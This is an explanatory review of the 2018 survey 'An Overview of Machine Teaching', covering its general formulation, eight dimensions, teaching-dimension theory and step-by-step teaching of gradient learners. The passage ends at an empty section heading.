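# "An Overview of Machine Teaching" (2018) by Zhu, Singla, Zilles and Rafferty

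## What the survey is and how it defines machine teaching

Machine teaching is the problem of choosing training data so that a given learner ends up with a model the teacher already has in mind. In ordinary machine learning, an algorithm fits a model to the examples it receives. Given emails marked as spam or not spam, for instance, it produces a rule that can sort new emails. In machine teaching, the teacher starts with the rule (the target model, θ*) and looks for examples from which the learner's own algorithm will produce it. The teacher and the learner can each be a person or a program. According to the page for the 2017 NeurIPS workshop *Teaching Machines, Robots, and Humans*, computational learning theorists took up the problem in the early 1990s, and by 2017 researchers in education, computer security and robotics had found their own versions of it.

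Xiaojin Zhu, Adish Singla, Sandra Zilles and Anna Rafferty posted "An Overview of Machine Teaching" on arXiv on 18 January 2018. Zhu lists it as a tutorial on his *Machine Teaching* page at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The paper puts the machine teaching problem into one general form, arranges existing work along eight dimensions and lists open questions.

They work in rather different fields. Zhu, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, studies machine learning broadly and is particularly interested in "inverse" problems such as machine teaching. Singla designs algorithms for systems in which people take part. He joined the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in October 2017, according to the Saarland Informatics Campus notice *Adish Singla to join MPI-SWS as tenure-track faculty*. Zilles holds a Canada Research Chair in computational learning theory at the University of Regina,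 and Rafferty, a computer scientist at Carleton College, applies machine learning to education. Their different backgrounds explain much of the survey's range, which includes both flashcard software and theorems about how few examples are enough for teaching.

The paper grew out of the 2017 workshop at the machine learning conference then called NIPS. A set of workshop slides with the same title (Singla and Zhu, 2017) already contained the central example, the general formula and eight dimensions. Zhu presented the example and the formula again in a talk, *Machine Teaching and its Applications* (Zhu, 2018), ten days before the survey appeared.

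### The threshold example

Suppose every item is a number between 0 and 1, and the right rule assigns "no" to items below some threshold and "yes" to the rest. The learner has to find the threshold to within 0.001.

If the examples arrive at random, the nearest of n examples lie about 1/n from the threshold, so an error of 0.001 takes about 1,000 examples. In active learning, the learner chooses its own queries. It asks about 0.5, learns which half contains the threshold, asks about the middle of that half, and so on. Ten questions shrink the interval to 1/1,024, so about 10 are enough.

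A teacher needs two examples. If the threshold is 0.618, the teacher can show the learner 0.617 labeled "no" and 0.619 labeled "yes". Every threshold consistent with both examples lies between those two numbers, so it is within 0.001 of the target.

The learner can't match this by asking cleverer questions. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) explain why in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, measuring information in bits, where each bit halves the remaining possibilities. A learner that doesn't know the answer in advance gains at most one bit per yes/no question on average, and gets the full bit only by splitting the possibilities evenly. This limit doesn't apply to the teacher. If all thresholds between 0 and 1 start out equally likely, the "no" at 0.617 removes 61.7 percent of them, which provides about 1.4 bits. The "yes" at 0.619 then removes all but an interval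 0.002 wide, which provides another 7.6 bits.

Counting examples, however, ignores how many digits each one needs. If the tolerance shrinks to a millionth, the teacher still needs only two examples, but they become 0.617999 and 0.618001. Ten yes/no answers carry at most ten bits, while two numbers with three decimal places take about twenty bits to write down, so the teacher's message is short only if each number counts the same regardless of its length. That is reasonable for many purposes. Showing a student another photograph takes more of the student's time, but choosing the photograph more carefully does not.

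A version space learner keeps every rule consistent with the examples so far. If the threshold can be any real number, no finite set of examples lets this learner identify it exactly, because infinitely many thresholds fit between the last "no" and the first "yes". A learner that always picks the midpoint between those two examples would identify 0.618 exactly from 0.617 and 0.619. How much a teacher can achieve therefore depends on what the learner does with the data, which the survey's general definition takes into account.

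### The general problem

Write D for the teaching set and θ̂ for the model the learner ends up with. The teacher's problem is then:

minimise TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η · TeachingCost(D), where θ̂ = MachineLearning(D)

TeachingRisk measures how far the learned model falls short of the target. It can be the distance between θ̂ and θ*, or the learned model's error rate on new items. TeachingCost measures the burden of the data, often just as the number of examples, though a teacher may give some examples more weight than others. The number η sets how much TeachingCost counts relative to TeachingRisk, so with a large η the teacher accepts a worse-taught learner to lower TeachingCost. MachineLearning stands for the learner's algorithm, which the teacher cannot change.

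That last clause makes the problem hard, because many learning algorithms are themselves optimisations. A typical one searches for the model that fits the data best while keeping the model's parameters small. The teacher's problem is therefore bilevel, meaning that one optimisation sits inside another. To evaluate a candidate teaching set, the teacher has to work out what the learner would make of it, which means solving the learner's whole problem again for each candidate. A pool of 100 items contains more than 75 million different sets of five, and checking them all would take a full training run for each. For some learners a formula replaces the search, but "An Overview of Machine Teaching" notes that even simple cases are NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently.

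They also give two constrained versions, which drop η and fix one of the quantities instead.

- *Least cost for sufficient learning:* minimise TeachingCost(D), subject to TeachingRisk(θ̂) ≤ ε.
- *Best learning within a budget:* minimise TeachingRisk(θ̂), subject to TeachingCost(D) ≤ B.

The threshold example fits both formulations if the cost is the number of examples and the risk is the error of the worst threshold still consistent with them. The least cost is then 2 for every tolerance ε in the example, however small, but at ε = 0 no finite teaching set is enough. With a budget of one example, the teacher's best choice is a "no" just below 0.618, which leaves the thresholds from there up to 1 and a worst error of about 0.382. With a budget of two, the teacher can bring the error as close to zero as desired but never to zero, so there is no best teaching set of two examples.

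If the target must be the only rule consistent with the examples, the smallest number of examples the teacher needs is the teaching dimension, the oldest measure in the field and the starting point of the next section. The general form also covers learners that return a single fitted model instead of a set of consistent rules, and it allows teaching that is good enough rather than exact.

### Why teach a model that is already known

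An obvious objection is that the teacher already knows θ*. A programmer who knows the right threshold would type 0.618 into the program rather than train it with examples.

According to the survey, many teachers can't transfer what they know directly to the student. A geology teacher knows the boundaries between types of rock but can't copy them into a student's head. The teacher can choose which rock samples to show, and a good account of how students learn from samples would help with that choice. The survey's other example is an attack on a spam filter that keeps adjusting to the mail it receives. An attacker might want the filter to settle on a rule that lets certain messages through, and can't access its settings but can send it email. Emails written to move the filter towards that rule are a teaching set under the definition, and security researchers call this practice data poisoning.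 The same formula covers both cases, despite their different purposes. Singla and Zhu made this point on a slide with a mock dictionary entry that defines "teaching" as, among other things, persuasion, attacking and poisoning.

Both cases can be viewed as communication. The target model θ* is a message, the training data are the language in which the teacher must write it, and the learner's algorithm is the decoder that turns the data back into a model. The teacher looks for data sets that decode to θ* and picks the one that takes the least effort to teach. There may be many such data sets, or none, in which case the teacher has to accept a model close to θ*.

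Teaching also differs from ordinary coding. An engineer who builds a communication system designs the encoder and decoder together, so that short signals can stand for long messages, but the geology teacher has to take the students as they are. If teacher and students could agree on a code beforehand, one arbitrary rock might stand for the whole syllabus, which would not count as teaching. Ruling out such codes is tricky in the theory.

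### Eight dimensions

After defining machine teaching, the survey describes teaching problems by where they fall on eight dimensions. The slides list the same eight, some under different names.

| Dimension in the survey | What varies | Name on the workshop slides |
|---|---|---|
| Who teaches whom | A person or a program in either role | Human vs. machine |
| Teaching signal | Examples the teacher makes up, or examples from a fixed pool | "What's in your training set" |
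| Batch or sequential | A set whose order does not matter, or a sequence whose order does | Batch vs. sequential |
| Teacher's knowledge of the learner | The learner's algorithm is known, partly known or unknown | Learner transparency |
| Learner's awareness | The learner treats examples as ordinary data, or knows a teacher chose them | Learner anticipation |
| One or many learners | One learner, or several who must share one teaching set | Number of learners |
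| Friend or foe | The teacher means to help the learner, or to attack it | Friend vs. foe |
| Theory or practice | Proofs about teaching, or methods that raise test scores | Theory vs. empirical |

The survey differs from the slides mostly in wording and order. Singla and Zhu's slides began with friend and foe, which the survey moves to seventh place and renames "angelic vs. adversarial". The survey refers to teaching their "clearbox" and "blackbox" learners as "model-based" and "model-free" teaching. In discussing what goes into the training set, the slides also distinguish an honest teacher, whose labels agree with θ*, from a liar, whose labels don't have to, and add a note about ethics.

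Most of the dimensions correspond to some part of the formula. The teaching signal determines what D may contain, and the teacher's knowledge of the learner determines how much of MachineLearning(D) the teacher can compute in advance. With many learners, a single D has to work for several algorithms. The mathematics is the same whether the teacher is friend or foe, as the spam filter showed. Theory or practice differs from the rest because it describes how researchers work on a teaching problem, and it could be asked in the same way in any other field.

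The dimensions aren't independent. On the slides, a machine that teaches a machine is an attacker, a machine that teaches a person is a tutor, and a person who teaches a machine is training a classifier quickly, so who teaches whom nearly determines whether the teacher is helpful or adversarial. The workshop didn't cover people teaching people. The eight dimensions depend on each other too much to serve as coordinates, so I would read them as a checklist of questions to ask about a teaching problem.

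### How later authors have used it

Later authors have mostly used the survey for its definition. In *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019) adopted its formula, including the teaching risk and teaching cost, and presented machine teaching to optimisation specialists as an emerging field. In *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, a review of how people correct software that outlines objects in images, Sporring (2026) cited the survey only for the distinction between active learning, in which the learner selects the query, and machine teaching, in which the teacher selects the examples with a learner in mind. Sporring argues that a person correcting an outline often does some of each, and that asking who makes which choice is more informative than labelling the whole application as one or the other.

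Mirenzi and Admoni drew on the threshold example to look for a better way for robots to learn people's preferences. In the usual method, the robot picks pairs of outcomes and asks which is better. They reasoned that the person should pick the pairs instead, since a teacher who knows the goal needs two examples where a questioning learner needs many. In their simulations, the robot needed about 1.6 rounds per dimension of the problem when it chose the questions, and about 0.8 when the teacher chose and knew exactly what the robot had learned so far. This reduction is much smaller than in the threshold example, which has a single dimension and lets the teacher place both points anywhere. It also shrank when four teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons, because each chose pairs without knowing what the robot had learned from the others.

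*Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, by Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020), is the clearest example of a paper that applies the survey's dimensions. The study asked 100 online workers to train an object recogniser on their phones, using 30 photographs of each of three objects, and then to try again from scratch. Hong and colleagues classified this set-up on all eight dimensions. A person teaches one program, in a batch, from a finite pool of labelled photographs. The teacher treats the program as a black box, tries to help it learn, and relies on rules of thumb. The program learns without taking into account that it is being taught.

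The exercise gave the researchers grounds for limiting their review of earlier research to batch teaching. It also led them to acknowledge the complication that people facing a black box may still make assumptions about what is inside, and their study examined those assumptions. Most participants varied their photographs sensibly, drawing on how people recognise objects from different sides and in different light, but the majority kept the same strategy on the second attempt.

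The survey's formula has been more widely used than its checklist. In an August 2019 lecture, also called *Machine Teaching* (Singla, 2019), Singla, who co-wrote the survey, simplified the checklist to three headings: the task, the learning agent, and what the teacher knows and can observe.

### The other "machine teaching"

Six months before the survey, Simard, Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft argued for a different kind of research under the same name. *Machine Teaching* (2017) defined machine teaching research as work that "aims at making the teacher more productive at building machine learning models", where the teacher is always a person. They wanted to let tens of millions of people who know a subject well but have never studied machine learning build models. One example is a paralegal who needs help sifting briefs.

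Simard and colleagues' approach lacks two things that the survey's formula takes as given, a fixed target and a specific learning algorithm. They describe someone building a classifier for gardening web pages who first counts the pages of botanical gardens as examples and later decides against them. Such a teacher discovers the target, θ*, while teaching, so a good teaching tool has to make it easy to change one's mind. In the survey's formula, a different algorithm generally calls for a different teaching set. Simard and colleagues wanted to shield the teacher from the algorithm so that engineers could swap one algorithm for another, as a programmer can change compilers without learning a new language. They accepted that an expert who tuned the algorithm would get better performance. Besides picking examples, their teachers define features (the properties of an item that the program takes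 into account) and break a hard concept into simpler ones.

Both senses apply when a person trains a program, and the researchers have had contact with each other. Zhu wrote a paper with Simard in 2016, and Simard spoke at the 2017 workshop. A press item kept by the University of Wisconsin-Madison, *‘Machine teaching’ is a thing, and Microsoft wants to own it*, reported that Zhu had used the term since 2013 and that he and Microsoft agreed their definitions overlap somewhat.

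Both senses of "machine teaching" are still in use. Taneja, Sikka and Goel (2022), in *A Framework for Interactive Knowledge-Aided Machine Teaching*, follow Microsoft and define it as an interactive process in which humans train a model by acting as its teacher. *Know Thy Student* (2022) gives the survey's definition, in which the teacher uses knowledge of the learner's algorithm and of θ* to work out an optimal training set. It cites Zhu's papers for this definition, but also Simard and colleagues, whose teacher knows neither the algorithm nor θ*.

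## Teaching with one set of examples: how few are enough

The oldest theory in the field assumes a version space learner, a teacher who gives all the examples at once without seeing how the learner responds, and a target θ* that the learner must identify exactly. The survey derives this case from its general formula by setting TeachingCost(D) to the number of examples in D and MachineLearning(D) to the set of all rules in the concept class that agree with D. TeachingRisk is zero if that set contains only θ*, and infinite otherwise. The teaching dimension (TD) of θ* is then the smallest number of examples that rules out every other rule in the class, and the TD of the class is the largest TD of any rule in it.

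### Why small teaching sets are hard to find

Each example excludes the rivals that would have labeled it differently. The teacher wants the fewest examples that together exclude every rival. Computer scientists call this the set cover problem. In a familiar version, the goal is to find the fewest radio masts that reach every town on a map.

Any set cover problem can also be turned into a teaching problem. The masts become the items, and the target labels every mast "no". Each town gets a rival rule that labels "yes" exactly those masts that reach the town. Showing a mast labeled "no" then excludes the rules of all the towns it reaches, so a smallest teaching set is a smallest set of masts that reaches every town. Finding a smallest teaching set is therefore at least as hard as set cover, which is NP-hard.

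A teacher who doesn't need the smallest possible set can build a set by repeatedly adding the example that excludes the most remaining rivals. With 1,000 rivals, this set is at most about 7.5 times the minimum size.

### Teaching dimension and VC dimension

Suppose we have 100 points and 101 rules. One rule labels every point "no", and each of the others labels a single point "yes" and the rest "no". Described by their "yes" points, the rules are the empty set and the 100 single-point sets. Chen, Cheng and Tang use this kind of class in *On the Recursive Teaching Dimension of VC Classes* to show where TD goes wrong.

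Teaching a single-point set takes one example, because a "yes" at its point excludes the other 100 rules. Teaching the empty set takes 100 examples, because each "no" excludes only the single-point set containing that point. The TD of the class is therefore 100, although every rule except the empty set needs only one example.

The VC dimension (VCD) of this class is only 1. VCD is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. These rules can label any one point "yes" or "no", but no rule labels two points "yes". The number of random examples a learner needs is roughly the VCD divided by the error it may make. Thresholds on a line also have VCD 1, which fits the 1,000 random examples needed for an error of 0.001.

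The gap between 100 and 1 arises partly because TD requires the learner to identify the rule exactly. After 99 examples labeled "no", two rules remain, and they differ at one point in 100. A learner who picked the wrong one would mislabel 1 percent of the points, an error that is acceptable in random learning.

TD can also be far smaller than VCD. Suppose we have 10 points and 1,024 rules, one for each way of labelling them "yes" or "no". For each rule, we then add a point that only that rule labels "yes". That point is enough to teach the rule, so the TD is 1, but the VCD is still 10 because the rules label the original 10 points in every possible way. Therefore, neither number bounds the other in general.

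The survey contrasts the TD with the VCD using a support vector machine (SVM), a program that learns a flat boundary, or hyperplane, between two groups of points. The hard-margin version separates its examples without error and puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest ones. With one example on each side, the boundary falls halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them. A teacher can therefore teach any hyperplane with two points that mirror each other across it. In d dimensions, the TD is 2 and the VCD of hyperplanes is d + 1.

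This comparison is less direct than it looks, because the 2 depends on how the SVM chooses among hyperplanes, while the 101 is a property of the hyperplanes themselves. A version space learner could not identify a hyperplane exactly from any finite set of examples, for the same reason it could not identify a real-valued threshold. As with the threshold, counting examples also ignores their length. In 100 dimensions, the two points contain 200 numbers.

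### A learner that knows how its teacher chooses

It seems absurd to spend 100 examples on "none of them". A person who saw one point labeled "no" might well conclude that there was no "yes" to show, since a helpful teacher would have shown it. Recursive teaching, which Zilles and three colleagues developed before she co-wrote the survey, turns this inference into a procedure:

1. Find the rules that need the fewest examples, and teach them with those examples.
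2. Remove these rules from the class, so that the remaining rules no longer have to be distinguished from them.
3. Repeat until no rules are left.

The recursive teaching dimension (RTD) is the largest number of examples that any round requires. In the class of 101 rules, the first round teaches the 100 single-point sets with one example each. The empty set is then the only rule left and needs no examples, so the RTD is 1. Chen and colleagues point out that the teacher and the learner can each work out the order of removal from the class without communicating.

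In preference-based teaching, the learner ranks the rules and picks the highest-ranked one that agrees with the examples, so the teacher doesn't have to exclude rules that the learner ranks below the target. The preference-based teaching dimension is the number of examples needed under the best possible ranking. Simon (2025) notes in *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs* that it equals the RTD for finite classes.

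With infinitely many rules, recursive teaching can fail even when preference-based teaching works. Suppose a threshold can be any real number strictly between 0 and 1. Recursive teaching can't begin, because no finite set of examples singles out any threshold. But a learner that prefers the highest threshold consistent with its examples will learn 0.618 exactly from a single "yes" at 0.618.

### Ruling out prearranged codes

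A theory that lets the learner use its knowledge of the teacher must define how much of that knowledge the learner may use. The survey describes an extreme case, called collusion, in which the teacher and learner number the rules and the points, and the teacher conveys the i-th rule by showing the i-th point, whatever its label. One example per rule is then enough for any countable class over a countable set of points, even though the example itself gives no evidence about the rule.

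The class of 101 rules allows a similar trick with correct labels. The teacher shows point 8 labeled "no" to mean "the rule for point 7", point 21 labeled "no" to mean "the rule for point 20", and so on. Each example fits its target rule but also fits 99 others, so the learner gets almost all the information from the code.

Sally Goldman and David Mathias proposed a test for collusion in the 1990s. Once a learner has chosen a rule, it must keep that rule when it receives further examples that agree with it. Suppose the learner receives "no" at 8 and "no" at 21. Both examples agree with the rule for point 7, so a learner that chose that rule after seeing the first example must keep it. Both also agree with the rule for point 20, so a learner that chose that rule after seeing the second example must keep it too. The learner can't return both rules from the same examples, so the code fails the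 test.

The same reasoning works for any class. Two rules clash if each agrees with the other's teaching set. The learner can then receive both teaching sets together, and would have to give two different answers to pass the test. If no two rules clash, at most one rule agrees with all the learner's examples and has its teaching set among them, so the learner can choose that rule. The no-clash teaching dimension (NCTD), introduced by Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles in 2019, is the smallest number of examples per rule that avoids all clashes. According to Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney (2026), in *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs*, no other way of teaching with a single set of examples passes the Goldman–Mathias test with fewer.

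NCTD never exceeds RTD for a finite class, because in recursive teaching the teaching set of the rule removed earlier always excludes the rule removed later. It can be smaller. Take two points and all four ways of labelling them. RTD is 2, since every single example leaves two rules. But one example per rule is enough to avoid clashes:

| First point | Second point | Teaching set |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | first point, "no" |
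| no | yes | second point, "yes" |
| yes | yes | first point, "yes" |
| yes | no | second point, "no" |

A learner that sees "no" at the first point has two candidates left, "no, no" and "no, yes". It chooses "no, no" because the teacher would have used the second point to teach "no, yes". The teacher and learner must both know this table, and a table with the two points' roles swapped would work equally well. So the Goldman–Mathias test still allows some conventions that look rather like a code.

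According to the survey, the field had no generally adopted notion of collusion in 2018. Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, describe the Goldman–Mathias test as the most commonly accepted one, but Simon and Telle (2026), in *Matching-based Parameters in Machine Teaching*, report arguments that it is unnatural in some applications. One alternative requires that no rule's teaching set contain another's, that adding rules never make a class easier to teach, and that adding points never make it harder.

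### Is RTD at most a constant times VCD?

This is the survey's main theoretical question, which Simon and Zilles (2015) had already posed in *Open Problem*. They asked whether a single constant works for every finite class. If one does, then any class that can be learned from few random examples can also be taught with few chosen ones. The converse is false, since the class with 1,024 extra points has RTD 1 and VCD 10.

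Doliwa, Fan and colleagues (2014) proved in *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression* that RTD is at most VCD for many natural classes, including every class with VCD 1. They also showed that there are rare exceptions. The smallest, which Manfred Warmuth discovered, has ten rules over five points. With the points arranged in a ring, five of the rules label two neighbours "yes", and the other five label two neighbours and the point opposite them "yes". The rules can label any two points in all four ways, and no three points in all eight, so VCD is 2. But each labelling of two points fits two or three rules, so every rule needs three examples and RTD is 3.

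| Measure | 100 points, at most one "yes" | Two points, all labellings | Warmuth's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| TD | 100 | 2 | 3 |
| RTD | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| NCTD | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In 2016 Chen and colleagues used programs that solve logical constraints to find a class of 100 rules over 12 points with VCD 3 and RTD 5. The ratio of 5/3 is still the highest known. Combining independent copies of the class gives arbitrarily large classes, but the ratio stays the same, so this can't refute the conjecture.

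For an upper bound, it is enough to show that every class with VCD d contains at least one rule that is easy to teach. Removing that rule can't raise the VCD, so the argument applies again to the rest. Christian Kuhlmann's 1999 proof for VCD 1 finds such a rule by choosing the labeled point that fits the fewest rules, but at least one. Suppose two rules fit it and disagree at a second point. Since the class can't label both points in all four ways, the rules outside the chosen group must all give the second point the same label. The opposite label then fits only some of the chosen group, and so fits fewer rules than the labeled point we chose. This contradicts the choice, so only one rule fits the chosen labeled point.

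For larger d, later proofs fix several points at a time. Chen and colleagues obtained the first bound that depended only on d, 2^(d+1)·(d − 2) + d + 4. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gives a bound of about 39.4d² − 3.6d, which is smaller when d is at least 8. For d = 20, the bound falls from 37.7 million examples to roughly 15,700. The newer proof builds up from patterns on few points to patterns on more. Going from x points to x + 1 adds a number of examples proportional to x, and these additions sum to a multiple of d². To reach a linear bound this way, each step would have to add only a constant number of examples, which Hu and colleagues identify as the bottleneck.

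These proofs all use versions of one greedy method, which repeatedly chooses the k labeled points that leave the fewest rules until a single rule remains. In *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions*, Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy (2025) showed that the method fails when k is small. For k = 1, they built classes of rectangles with VCD at most 4, arranged in levels that each contain more than twice as many rectangles as all the lower levels together. The greedy choice removes one level at a time, so the teaching set grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. For k from 2 up to a small constant times d, they found classes where the teaching set grows with the logarithm of that logarithm. Both logarithmic terms can increase without limit while VCD stays fixed.

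The rectangle classes don't disprove the conjecture, because each contains a rule that can be taught with at most two examples. The greedy method with k = 1 misses that rule, but the method would find an easiest rule in one step if k were as large as that rule's smallest teaching set. Compton and colleagues rule out a proof by sharper analysis of the small-k version, so a successful proof probably has to consider many points together.

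Progress since then has been on special classes. Simon proved that for two families of classes built from networks, RTD equals VCD or is one less. In May 2026, Simon and Telle still called the general question a "big open problem" and gave the quadratic bound as the best result so far.

### Does NCTD ever exceed VCD?

Nobody has found a class in which it does. It doesn't in Warmuth's class, where two examples per rule are enough to avoid clashes. If a rule has two "yes" points, the teacher can show both; if it has three, the teacher can show the isolated "yes" point and the next "yes" point clockwise.

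Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, claim to prove that NCTD is at most VCD for every finite class. Their method repeatedly removes rules that are each the only one to fit some labelling of d points, where d is the VCD. It relies on a lemma that such a labelling always exists. The lemma is false for Warmuth's class, which has VCD 2 but no labelling of two points that fits exactly one rule. The lemma would also imply that RTD never exceeds VCD, which is false for the same class. The proof therefore fails, though the theorem could still be true.

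In October 2026 Khazaliya and Kuske described the question as open. They confirmed the inequality for classes in which each rule consists of a point and its neighbours in a planar network (one that can be drawn without crossing lines). Two examples are always enough for these classes. But deciding whether one is enough is NP-complete for certain families of such rules, so computing NCTD is hard even when it is at most two.

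### Sample compression and the 2026 proof

The question about RTD drew wider interest because it seemed connected to an older conjecture about sample compression. A sample compression scheme takes a labeled sample and keeps a few of its examples, from which it can recover all the sample's labels. For rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides, a scheme can keep the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest "yes" points. The smallest rectangle around them gives every point in the sample its correct label, however large the sample. The conjecture is that every class with VCD d has a scheme that keeps at most a constant times d examples. When the survey appeared, the best known general bound was exponential in d.

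*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) proves that O(d² log² d) examples are enough, along with O(d log² d) extra bits, but the linear conjecture remains open. A multi-agent AI system called Cogentic, running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model, found the proof autonomously. Warmuth, who introduced sample compression with Nick Littlestone in 1986, is a coauthor.

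The scheme puts all the rules in a fixed order and keeps a set of points from the sample without using their labels. For each way the class can label those points, it takes the first rule in the order that labels them that way. It then predicts every label by a weighted majority vote of these rules, using a smaller set of labeled examples to determine the weights. These predictions are correct on the whole sample.

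This resembles preference-based teaching, since both use an order to pick one rule from many, but the new bound doesn't apply to RTD. A compression scheme can keep only points from the sample it receives, while recursive teaching can use any point in the domain. In the class of 101 rules, suppose the target is the rule for point 7 and the sample contains 30 other points, all labeled "no". The compression scheme can keep nothing and return the empty set, which is correct on all 30 points. A recursive teacher has to show point 7, since otherwise the learner would choose the wrong rule.

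Compression is also hard to turn into teaching because the weighted vote may produce a labelling that matches no rule in the class. For some special classes, Doliwa and colleagues found a way to convert certain teaching plans into compression schemes and back. But even if such a conversion worked for every class and kept the same number of examples, the 2026 proof would give RTD a bound of order d² log² d, slightly weaker than the 2017 bound.

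## Teaching step by step: machines, people and robots

Many learners change their model a little after each example, so the teacher has to choose a sequence of examples rather than a set. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, works like this. People are also sensitive to the order of examples.

### Why order matters

Suppose a learner predicts a number y by multiplying a number x by its model θ. After each example (x, y), it updates the model:

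θ ← θ − α(θx − y)x

Here θx − y is the error in the learner's prediction, and the learning rate α sets how strongly the learner corrects it. Suppose α is 0.5 and θ starts at 0. The example (1, 2) moves θ to 1, and (1, 0) then moves it back to 0.5. In the reverse order, (1, 0) changes nothing because the learner already predicts 0, and (1, 2) then moves θ to 1. A learner that fitted both examples at once by least squares would get 1 in either order.

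These two examples contradict each other, since no θ gives both 2 and 0 at x = 1. If all the labels agree with one target, order makes no difference to this learner, because each example multiplies the learner's distance from the target by 1 − αx², and the product is the same in any order.

In a model with two parameters, the order of the examples can matter even when both labels are consistent with the target. Suppose the learner starts at (0, 0) and the target is (1, 0). The example x = (√2, 0), y = √2 moves the learner to the target, and x = (1, 1), y = 1 then leaves it there. If the examples are swapped, the learner moves to (0.5, 0.5) and then to (1, 0.5), so it does not reach the target.

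### What the teacher may show

In the one-number model, suppose the target is 1 and the learner again starts at 0 with α = 0.5. How fast the learner reaches the target depends on what the teacher is allowed to send.

| Teacher | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free to give false labels | (1, 2) | Exact in one step |
| Truthful, limited to x = 1 | (1, 1), repeated | Error halves each step; below 0.001 after 10 steps |
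| Truthful, free to choose x | (√2, √2) | Exact in one step |

In the survey's terms, the first teacher is a liar and the other two are honest. The second has a pool of one item, while the third constructs its own example. Adding an item with x = 1.2 to the pool would cut the number of steps from 10 to 6. Adding one with x = 2 would not help, because even with true labels the learner would alternate between 0 and 2 forever.

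Lying and constructing an example are equally fast here, but they require different knowledge. A teacher who lies using x = 1 has to send the label 2 − θ, so they must know the learner's current model θ. An honest teacher who constructs the example (√2, √2) needs to know only α, because that example works from any starting point.

In practice, a teacher may not be free to make up items or lie to students. According to the survey, made-up items can look like nonsense to a human student, and lying raises ethical questions. A teacher can instead modify real items, for example by cropping or rotating photographs, and an attacker can slightly alter existing training data.

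### Choosing the next example

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, worked out how to choose each example for a learner that uses gradient descent. They split the effect of an example into two parts:

new squared distance = old squared distance + α² · difficulty − 2α · usefulness

Difficulty is the squared size of the gradient, which is the learner's correction before α scales it. Usefulness measures how well the correction points towards the target. For the learner above, starting at 0 with target 1, the numbers are:

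| Example | Difficulty | Usefulness | New squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| (√2, √2) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 16 | 4 | 1 |

The example (2, 2) is the most useful but so difficult that the learner overshoots. Liu and colleagues' "omniscient" teacher, which has access to the learner's model and algorithm, picks the example that brings the learner closest to the target at each step. When it taught a program to tell handwritten digits apart, it tended to start with easy images and move on to harder ones. Teachers often recommend this order, which machine learning researchers call curriculum learning, but nobody had programmed the omniscient teacher to follow it.

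To test whether order mattered, Liu and colleagues had a learner draw at random from all the examples the teacher had selected. This learner learned more slowly than the one that received the teacher's sequence. Random drawing may also have changed how often each example appeared, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of order.

They also proved that, under certain conditions, the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. The honest teacher limited to x = 1 achieves this, taking 10 steps to reach an error of a thousandth and 20 to reach a millionth. For models with more parameters, a pool has to contain items pointing in enough directions. If every item lies along one axis, the teacher can never correct an error along another.

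Picking the best next example doesn't always give the shortest sequence. In *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018) treated teaching like steering a vehicle to a destination in the least time, with the model as the vehicle's position and each example as a turn of the wheel. Their model had two numbers, and the target was (1, 0). They used the same update rule with a learning rate of 0.01, and limited both the length of x and the size of y to 1.

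| Starting model | Steps, best next example | Steps, planned sequence | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 219 | 151 | 31% |
| (0, 2.5) | 241 | 153 | 37% |
| (−1.5, 0.5) | 310 | 259 | 16% |

Planning helps because this learner can move faster in some directions than in others. At (0, 2.5), an example that pushes the model straight towards zero can produce a prediction error of 3.5, which gives a step of 0.035. An example that pushes it directly sideways produces an error of at most 1, which gives a step of at most 0.01. An indirect route can therefore take fewer steps than one that gets as close as possible to the target at every step.

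Lessard and colleagues also showed that, as the learning rate approaches zero, there is always a fastest route that stays within a single plane, even if the model has thousands of numbers, which makes planning much easier. But they proved this for only one kind of learner, and their teacher can choose any label within the limit, which makes it a liar in the survey's terms. Their mathematical conditions also identify only candidates for the fastest route. Starting from (−2, 1), they found two candidates that took different times.

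### Does it help to watch the learner?

A human tutor who sees a student make a mistake changes the next exercise. "An Overview of Machine Teaching" raises the question of how much a teacher can gain by adapting in this way. With the gradient learner above, a teacher gains nothing by adapting if it knows the learner's starting point and update rule, because it can compute every response in advance.

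In *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018) studied whether adapting to the learner helps when teaching version space learners. If such a learner has no preference among the rules still consistent with the examples, or ranks them in a fixed order, adapting doesn't reduce the number of examples needed in the worst case, because the teacher has to exclude the same competing rules whichever rule the learner currently holds. Adapting can help only if the learner's preferences depend on its current rule and ties leave the teacher unsure which rule the learner will choose next.

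The main example uses rectangles on a grid. The learner has to find which cells are "yes", and it prefers to move as few edges of its current rectangles as possible. Suppose it starts with an unwanted rectangle one cell high and 15 cells wide. The teacher labels the middle cell "no", and the learner can keep either the seven cells on the left or the seven on the right. A teacher who sees which side it kept can label the middle of those seven, then the middle of the remaining three, then the last cell, using four examples in total. A teacher who can't see the learner has to label all 15 cells, since any unlabelled cell might be the one the learner keeps.

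Chen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the ratio between the two kinds of teacher grows at least in proportion to n / log n, where n is the number of cells in the learner's initial rectangles. This result applies to a learner with two rectangles whose target may be a single rectangle. In their simulations, teachers that didn't adapt did well in the other cases.

### One account of batch and sequential teaching

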